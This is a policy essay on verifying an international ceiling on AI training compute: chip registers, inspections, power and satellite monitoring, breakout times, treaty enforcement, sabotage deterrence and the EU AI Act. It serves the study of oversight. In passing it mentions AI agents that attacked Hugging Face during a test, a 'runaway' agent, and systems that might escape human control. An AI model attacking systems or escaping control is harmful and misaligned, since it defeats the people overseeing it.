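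According to Koopmanschap and Barten, published proposals for a ceiling range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for each, and its last column is based partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of data-centre cooling.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips to reach it in 90 days | Power | What the site would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | A giant complex, nearly half the size of Colossus 2 |
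| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | A large building with rows of cooling towers or water-cooled chillers |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | A building with air-cooled chillers, like a hospital |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | Three or four shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |

### The MIRI draft agreement

The lowest of these ceilings comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about four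 times the proposed ceiling. The treaty would let people keep using existing models.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore exceed the lower threshold undetected, but it would need to link many such clusters to exceed the upper one in a reasonable time.

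MIRI's researchers accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions in stages. Governments with more modest aims could also use the early stages, since limiting training runs to 10^26 operations would require many of the same checks.

### Seven layers of checking

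*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions. Did the declared training runs happen as described? Did they follow the rules? Were the same data centres used for anything else? Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips? A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so good checks on three of these questions do little to make up for a poor check on the fourth.

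| Layer | What it could detect | What it exposes | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that go missing between the factory and a declared site | Who owns how many chips | Partly. Manufacturers have sales records, but Washington and Beijing share no register. |
| Data-centre declarations | Gaps between what an owner reports and what others observe | Locations, capacity and types of work | The method is simple, but the two governments have not agreed to exchange declarations. |
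| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Little from satellites. Power records also reveal other industries. | Satellites, yes. Power records need the other government's cooperation. |
| Inspections | Missing chips and signs of tampering | The layout of a site and its security | An established method, but neither side has a right of access. |
| Checks of training records | False descriptions of a training run | Weights, data and methods, unless secure hardware hides them | Only as research and small trials. |
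| Monitoring in chips or networks | Undeclared work on known chips | Potentially everything the chips process | Some security features are on sale, but they may not withstand a determined state. |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough people know about | Trade and state secrets, if the questions are too broad | Governments could start quickly. |

### Finding the chips

A chip register would record each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre. Inspectors would then check a random sample from time to time until the owners destroyed the chips. This system would be easiest to apply to chips from TSMC. For Huawei's chips, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, or at least reliable production figures.

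Governments could also check from a distance whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The United States needs such checks to enforce its export rules, so it could gain experience with them before negotiating a treaty.

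The main gap is the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. The 10^26 training run would need only about 3 per cent of that million.

Owners would also declare where their chips are and what the chips are being used for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but they point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. Even a false declaration is useful, because it gives others a claim to test. A site with 10,000 chips should draw about 14 MW, so an owner who declares that number would have to explain a draw of 45 MW.

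Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the result is physically plausible, because cooling towers are rarely economic below 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets.

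Power records are also limited as a way to identify training clusters. Unlike an office, a training cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in a utility's records at all.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the number needed for the 10^26 run. The government could also spread the work over 32 sites, each with 1,000 chips and drawing 1.4 MW. Training across distant sites is harder, but Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which it loses little efficiency. Outside observation therefore can't verify a ceiling of 10^26 on its own.

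However, hiding a site creates other risks of detection. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss. But few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a government secretly uses 1 per cent of its registered chips for a banned run, and inspectors examine 300 registered chips at random. The probability that they pick at least one of the misused chips is

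1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

The number of checks needed is the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, as long as the chips inspectors are looking for make up 1 per cent of it. But a fixed number of chips is a smaller share of a larger register. The 32,000 chips for the 10^26 run are 3.2 per cent of a register of one million, so 92 checks would be enough. They are only 0.16 per cent of a register of 20 million, which would require almost 1,900 checks. Checks on registered chips, however many, provide no information about unregistered ones.

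The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a misused chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, set out this approach to verification in detail. It proposed that the chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. A chip that worked on a banned run for 30 days would then have a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one incriminating fingerprint.

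An inspector would compare the chip's serial number with the register, read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of physical tampering. If the owner did not want foreigners in the building, it could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site instead.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes a world stock of chips equal to 30 million H100s, which today's stock has probably passed. Catching smaller runs also takes more inspectors, so MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need about ten times as many.

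### Checking what the chips did

In Shavit's scheme, the developer has to keep a transcript of every large training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights, because a fingerprint of the weights doesn't show how they were produced. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments. If they started from one saved version and ended close to the next, the transcript would probably be genuine. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, because the same training rarely produces identical numbers twice. A cheating developer could exploit that tolerance to invent a plausible transcript, and researchers have not yet found tests that rule this out.

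The transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal, so Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral data centre that both governments have examined and continue to oversee. The developer would supply its records, the inspectors would supply their tests, and the computer would release only the result. Fingerprints saved during training would show whether the records were real.

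A simpler version already works among parties that are not enemies. In a trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, approved code examined private data without revealing it to the other side. The trial used confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips that keeps data secret while a program works on it. Ben Harack, writing in Lawfare in April 2026, thought this good enough for commercial models, but warned that if the United States or China tried hard to break it, it "might be foolhardy to bet against them".

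Accurate transcripts would still leave out any run that the developer did not declare. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for missing computing power. If a data centre secretly spends a fifth of its time on other work, its declared work will seem slower than expected, or its chips will use more electricity than that work requires. Power meters are much cheaper than new chips, but they leave a margin of error. A site as large as Colossus 2 could power about 680,000 H100-class chips. If inspectors could account for its computing only to within 5 per cent, the owner could hide the equivalent of 34,000 chips, enough for the entire 10^26 run.

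Monitoring inside the chip could be far more precise, because the chip would record what it ran and sign the record. But the party under suspicion owns the chip and can take it apart in private. According to Intel, researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing technologies and related security functions. Some flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

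Separate devices avoid some of these problems. They could record the data that passes between chips, and both governments could inspect their design. A thorough system might need millions of devices, one for every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record the traffic at a single point instead, where the data centre connects to the outside world. This would give inspectors evidence about how a known site uses its chips, but it would not help them find a hidden site.

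Research on these devices has received so little money that the five years of serious effort have hardly begun. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for one leading design in 2024, less than the price of 140 H100s, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for similar work in 2025.

### People who know

Training a frontier model has usually involved hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew about a banned run had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent with 287 people and 18 per cent with 20.

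A state that planned to cheat would choose a small team and watch it closely. Its members would also influence one another, so the true probability could be far lower than calculated. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence someone unnoticed. They also propose anonymous reporting and paid rewards. Even so, a Chinese engineer would probably take a much greater personal risk by reporting a violation than an American one would, and Washington could not assume that a lack of reports from China meant compliance.

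Interviews might catch people who did not intend to reveal anything, if their accounts contradicted one another or the records. Inspectors would need to follow a fixed list of questions so that they did not learn other secrets. Both methods will become weaker if AI does more of the work of building AI, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the most serious objection to compute limits. The MIRI draft estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP, 32,000 chips and 45 MW to train today would take about 11,000 chips and 15 MW a year later. After about 16 months it would need less than 10 MW, and satellites might no longer find the site. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's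 language models, alone reduced the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2.

Governments could lower the ceiling every year to keep up. By Shavit's method, 23 inspectors could enforce a ceiling of 10^26 operations. If the ceiling fell threefold each year, governments would need about 630 inspectors after three years, even if the world bought no more chips. Hidden sites would be a bigger problem, because they would keep getting smaller.

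MIRI would also restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might verify such restrictions. Software could scan people's questions to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of banned work. Inspectors could also check training data for prohibited methods. Secret laboratories could still discover better algorithms and use them on secret chips, but not on monitored chips, which would include those in all the largest data centres.

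This would slow progress, but inspectors would have to question scientists and screen their work, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. MIRI's researchers acknowledge the danger of abuse but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power much more. That argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is near.

Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computing power can hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models, so that governments can understand what these models do and prepare defences before others can build them cheaply. This approach works well for slowing frontier development and testing models properly, but it is less well suited to a permanent freeze, because each improvement in algorithms would take a hidden cluster further ahead of everyone who had stopped.

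### Distillation and longer thinking

Distillation takes so little compute that a ceiling on training would not prevent it while powerful models from before the agreement remained in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for the further training of existing models. But 32 chips could perform that much computation in 90 days, so inspectors would rarely catch a violation from outside.

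The companies that run the powerful models are better placed to notice distillation, because it requires large numbers of their models' answers. A treaty could require them to look for customers who collect answers on that scale. It could also count the compute used to produce those answers towards the new model's limit. Distillation is mainly a way of catching up, so it would do more to spread existing capabilities than to create a superintelligence in secret.

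Models can also gain capability when people run them. Since 2024 developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and a model often does better with more compute for this. A limit on training doesn't cover that compute. Inspectors could check some of this use, because the methods that Baker and colleagues describe also apply to running models on thousands of chips over several months. They would probably miss someone running a single dangerous model on a few dozen chips.

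MIRI's researchers cite this problem as a reason to stop early. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

### Old chips and military sites

MIRI's researchers argue that the danger from old chips depends on how many are unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's compute. They are responding to the argument that old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon make up most of that compute. Old chips do wear out, but if a fifth of a hidden stock failed every year while algorithms improved threefold, the remaining chips could still achieve 2.4 times as much as the year before (0.8 × 3).

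Searching for existing chips before an agreement takes effect is therefore safer than waiting for them to become obsolete. Governments could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips if their owners register them by a certain date. Without an amnesty, China in particular would have to admit to purchases that broke American law, and its companies might prefer to keep the chips hidden.

Neither army will let foreign inspectors move freely around its data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may still have to cover secret military computing, which is one reason they want a neutral site where computers do the checking. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive facilities where possible, so that inspecting one reveals little about the other.

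Until such a site exists, the two governments could allow each army a fixed number of unmonitored chips and try to ensure that it had no more. An army with 3,000 H100-class chips would need about two years and eight months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could still adapt existing models and run them in secret. A year later, a threefold improvement in algorithms would let it reach the same capability in under 11 months, so the allowance would have to shrink. Generals would probably resist that because their forces would by then depend on those chips for everyday work.

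## Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose a Chinese army data centre is allowed 3,000 unmonitored chips, and American sensors show it drawing 42 megawatts, enough to power ten times as many. The US government has evidence of a breach, but it must still decide how sure it is, whom to tell, and what it can do before the site finishes its training run.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore that country to the position it would have had without an agreement, and military measures that go further. Under a limit on AI training, the injured country could restore its position by resuming its own training runs, but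 only if it still had time to catch up.

### Why detection alone does not deter

Most evidence from outside a site is ambiguous. The extra power might feed banned chips, or it might feed a workshop next door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state cheats in one year out of ten, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the years with cheating and 5 per cent of the years without. The probability that an alarm is correct is

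0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67 per cent.

That justifies demanding an explanation, but it is a poor basis for bombing a building.

Better evidence may come from an intercepted call or an engineer inside the site. Publishing it could end the interception or get the engineer arrested. If Washington keeps the evidence secret, other governments have to take its word, and many have been reluctant to do so since it presented false intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council in 2003.

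Deterrence does not require near-certain detection, according to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in frontier development. With the model's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating if its rival does not respond, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of a timely response exceeds

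(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent.

But the model assumes that the rival responds to every timely finding. If the rival acted on only half, because the evidence was unclear or its allies hesitated, the required chance of detection would be 64 per cent. A government may therefore gain as much from responding more reliably as from better satellites.

### How long a breakout takes

For a compute limit, breakout time (from abandoning the limit to gaining the banned capability) depends mainly on how many chips a state has. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^27 FLOP. A state with 500,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, expels the inspectors and starts one. It needs

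10^27 ÷ (500,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days.

With 100,000 chips it needs about 289 days. In each case the number of chips multiplied by the number of days is about 29 million.

If a state expelled inspectors, everyone would notice at once, but its purpose might be unclear. After Russia suspended New START inspections in 2023, US officials reported that Russia still stayed below the treaty's limits, according to *After New START* (2026). Suppose Washington takes 30 days to establish that a banned run is under way, 30 to agree on a response with its allies, and 60 to make that response effective. If the run needs 29 million chip-days, the treaty would have to cap the state's stock at about 240,000 chips to make the run last those 120 days. If the state cheated in secret and detection took another 60 days, the cap would have to be about 160,000.

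Later cuts lengthen the breakout time much more than the first ones do. Going from 500,000 chips to 400,000 adds two weeks, while going from 200,000 to 100,000 adds almost five months.

A state could also add chips after breaking out. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre is around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). If a state with 100,000 chips brought another 400,000 into service after 120 days, it would finish on day 154 instead of day 289. A cap therefore has to cover chips in warehouses, and inspectors have to watch the factories. Algorithmic progress matters as much, since cutting the necessary compute threefold in a year would reduce 289 days to 96.

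Current stocks are far above any of these caps. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and China has a tenth. If each country could link all its chips for a single run, which neither can, the United States could perform 10^27 FLOP in two days and China in two weeks. To get down to 240,000 each, China would have to give up almost nine-tenths of its chips and the United States more than 98 per cent. Neither is likely to agree, because both use those chips to serve customers.

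The two governments could keep more chips if the chips needed regular permission to work. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include licences built into a chip's firmware. If both governments had to renew these licences every 30 days, a state with 500,000 chips could complete only about half of the banned run before the licences expired, unless it bypassed the licensing.

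The time available also shrinks as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its stock of compute keeps growing. Detecting the breach after ten months would therefore be soon enough if the cheating began on the first day, but too late if it began a year later. These figures rest on assumptions, not on estimates of what China can do, but the mechanism is plausible. Freezing chip stocks would keep the time from shrinking, except for the effect of better algorithms.

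### From a question to withdrawal

A treaty can set out in advance how to respond to a suspected breach, so that governments don't have to decide during a crisis. The timetable below is hypothetical and fast by diplomatic standards.

| Response | Days allowed | Complete by | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | 10 | Day 10 | Some embarrassment |
| Challenge inspection | 20 | Day 30 | The accused state exposes a sensitive site for nothing |
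| Suspension of reciprocal benefits | 15 | Day 45 | Lost trade, which can resume |
| Sanctions | 60 | Day 105 | Economic damage and probably retaliation |
| Withdrawal | 120 | Day 225 | The end of the agreement |

A banned run on 500,000 chips would finish on day 58, while governments were still preparing sanctions. On 100,000 chips it would finish on day 289, so governments could complete every step of the response with four days to spare, even if nobody noticed the run for the first 60 days.

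A clarification request should ask a question that the other side can answer with evidence, such as what the extra 38 megawatts at the army data centre are for. The incident channel would be a suitable place to ask it. If the answer is unconvincing, the accuser can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site of its choice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand them since 1997 but have apparently never used it, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish. An AI agreement could make the right more useful by treating a refused inspection as grounds for the next step, so that nobody has to prove what is inside the building.

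Suspending benefits works only if the accused state is receiving some. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would restrict exports of the best chips to any country that an international inspectorate had not found compliant. A supplier could stop deliveries at once, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later breaks the agreement. The United States would also have to start selling or renting its best chips to China before it could threaten to stop, because it already withholds them.

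Sanctions usually take months or years to have much effect, so they would rarely stop a training run already under way. They could, however, make a second breach less attractive.

Withdrawal frees the injured state to restore its position, but most treaties require notice. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A state with 500,000 chips could still complete two banned runs in that time. The injured state therefore needs a separate right to suspend its own obligations within days if the other side expels inspectors or refuses a challenge inspection.

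### Five years of argument over one missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) had almost all of these steps, but they took far too long for an AI agreement. It allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records, long after both sides had destroyed their declared missiles. The ban had no end date, and the parties still had satellites and a commission in which they could raise complaints. Longer inspection rights might not have helped much, since inspectors could visit only the sites that the treaty designated.

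In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. Russia countered that American MK-41 launchers broke the treaty, according to NTI (2019). Washington published little evidence, to protect its sources, and did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. A year later American intelligence explained why the case was hard to prove. It said Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Only the two sets of tests together showed that the missile could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

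Russia said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, just under the limit. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch container in Moscow, but American officials stayed away because a container doesn't show how far a missile can fly. An inspection might not have settled the question either unless both sides had agreed beforehand how to measure the range.

NATO as a whole endorsed the accusation only in December 2018, more than four years after Washington made it. The United States then gave Russia 60 days to comply, and talks in Geneva failed in January. NATO demanded the verifiable destruction of every 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States suspended its participation on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. A senior American official told Good Morning America that Russia had by then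 fielded "multiple battalions" of the missile.

Washington had also begun to restore its military position. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*, Congress required a programme for a comparable American missile in the 2018 defence law and approved $48 million for research the following year. Two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. None of this brought Russia back into compliance. Trump had complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, so Russia may have doubted that compliance would save the treaty.

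An AI agreement could avoid some of these weaknesses. Inspection rights should last as long as the limits and cover suspicious undeclared sites. The parties should also agree in advance what evidence would resolve a dispute. But politics took up most of the five years between accusation and withdrawal, and better procedures would shorten such a delay only if leaders wanted a quick answer.

### The end of New START

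New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that he now wants a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

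He also wants China to take part. Beijing refuses because its arsenal is only a fraction of the size of the other two, The New Arab reports. China could refuse a compute cap for the same reason. Equal limits would suit Beijing better, but the United States would then have to make almost all the cuts.

The Federation of American Scientists adds that budget cuts at the State Department and in the nuclear and intelligence agencies have left fewer people to negotiate and monitor a successor treaty. An AI agreement would need many of the same skills. More encouragingly, the Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Washington and Moscow have agreed to keep talking. But Washington and Moscow let limits lapse on missiles that both know how to count, so neither Washington nor Beijing will readily accept new limits on chips.

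### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think governments will stop a dangerous AI project by force, whether or not there is a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate them. Because each side knows this, neither should try to build one.

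The attacks would escalate gradually. A government might begin by spying on a project and quietly corrupting its training run. It could then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and strike them with missiles only as a last resort. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what would provoke an attack, to build data centres far from cities, and to let each other verify what the chips are doing.

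MAIM answers Iklé's question well. A government that fears for its survival has its own reason to respond, and it can act without a vote by its allies or proof that would satisfy a court. A cyberattack could also take effect within the 58 days of a fast breakout, whereas sanctions probably could not. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. It describes today's projects as easy targets because their data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security.

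The threat might be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and others would learn its intentions from its refusal to answer questions. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to a treaty, because a government will accept a halt more readily if it can detect and stop violations.

Sabotage would have to be thorough, however. If an attack destroyed half of the 500,000 chips on day 29, halfway through the training run, the remaining chips would need another 58 days to finish. The run would end on day 87, only 29 days late, provided that the developer had kept a copy of the partly trained weights. Copies of the finished model could then be anywhere.

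### Objections and replies

Critics say MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that the threat of sabotage depends on a stage of progress that outsiders can recognise and interrupt.

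Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as that stage. Abecassis objects that it could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months or years, and that governments could choose an earlier line if necessary. They also argue that vague threats can work, since nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory could go from mostly to fully automated research without any change visible by satellite.

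Projects may also be hidden underground or have their training spread over many locations, as Wildeford and Delaney mention. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that counting chips can miss a better algorithm, and that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Washington might also make the opposite mistake and sabotage a Chinese chip stockpile meant for an ordinary cloud service.

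Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would help. That is fair, but a false alarm does more harm if the other side has an attack ready. MAIM therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty. For the same reasons, it would work better against one giant data centre than against several small ones.

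The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and their threat would then not be credible. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would deter a state, because halting its programme would lose it the programme just as surely as an attack would, so it might as well carry on.

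Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. They expect this view to spread as governments grasp what is at stake. It may, but the victim would have to share it at the moment of the attack. The United States would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Tennessee as legitimate self-defence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. If developers made their systems resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rival governments could stop them only with missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

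MAIM would also undermine the incident channel. If American doctrine included covert attacks on Chinese computers, Beijing would have more reason to doubt a message calling a runaway American agent an accident. The two governments could exempt hospitals and other civilian services from sabotage, but the same commercial data centre may serve hospitals and train a frontier model.

Other strategists would make a breakout less decisive instead of threatening to stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI sector more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Washington and Beijing could each start by protecting their nuclear forces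 and power grids against more capable AI. This would give the injured side more time to check its evidence before responding, though it would not prevent a breach.

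## European law and industry as leverage

None of these responses depends on the European Union, which takes no part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Europe has things both sides want. American developers sell to its 450 million people, a Dutch company builds the machines used to make every leading AI chip, and EU funds help pay for new weapons. But Europeans run their own AI largely on American chips, models and data centres, so they can't put much pressure on Washington without risking their own supply.

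### What the AI Act requires of frontier models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a product-safety law for AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Council and the Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's original draft lacked (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026). Under the definitions collected in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface.

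The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption probably covers every American frontier model. It can miss strong models from developers with less compute, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose training took less than half the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it then has to show that the classification is justified.

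Providers of these models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. In 2025 most leading American developers signed a code of practice that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if an incident badly disrupts critical infrastructure. These deadlines are mostly shorter than California's, so the EU may learn of an accident before any American authority does.

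However, the duties start only when a company places the model on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test. If a company had a similar accident with a model it had not yet released, it might not have to report the accident to Brussels.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts to test a model and to request access to the model, including its source code. If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also allows it to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

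Withdrawing a model from the European market would work best if customers reach it through the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. In either case, the company can go on training in California and selling everywhere else. The Commission can probably make developers test more carefully, because testing costs them much less than losing the European market would, but it could hardly make them stop building more capable models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks Brussels still lacks a credible response to a system that might escape human control.

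### One model, civilian and military

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Recital 24 explains how to treat mixed cases (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). An example would be a model that a European company trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells to businesses, and that an army then adapts to propose targets.

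| Version | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The model, sold to businesses | Yes. The developer has all the duties for a model with systemic risk. |
| Hospital software that uses the model | Yes, as a system. The duties depend on what the software does. |
| Targeting software that the army builds on the model | No. The developer keeps its duties for the underlying model. |
| Image-analysis software sold to both the army and the police | Yes. The supplier must comply, but the army's own use is exempt. |
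| The army's targeting software, lent to the police to find a fugitive's car | Yes. The police must make sure that it complies. |
| A separate model trained only for the army | Probably not, but the wording is unclear. |

The last case is unclear because the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". A strict reader could therefore conclude that the military exclusion doesn't cover models. But Article 2(3) also leaves national security to the member states, and no government is likely to let the Commission test its army's model.

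The developer has tested the civilian model, but in practice European law doesn't require anyone to test the targeting software fine-tuned from it, even though fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than an army needs for fine-tuning.

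Courts may narrow the exclusion somewhat. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it fits poorly with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes much police work. A narrower reading would probably affect border surveillance more than battlefield weapons.

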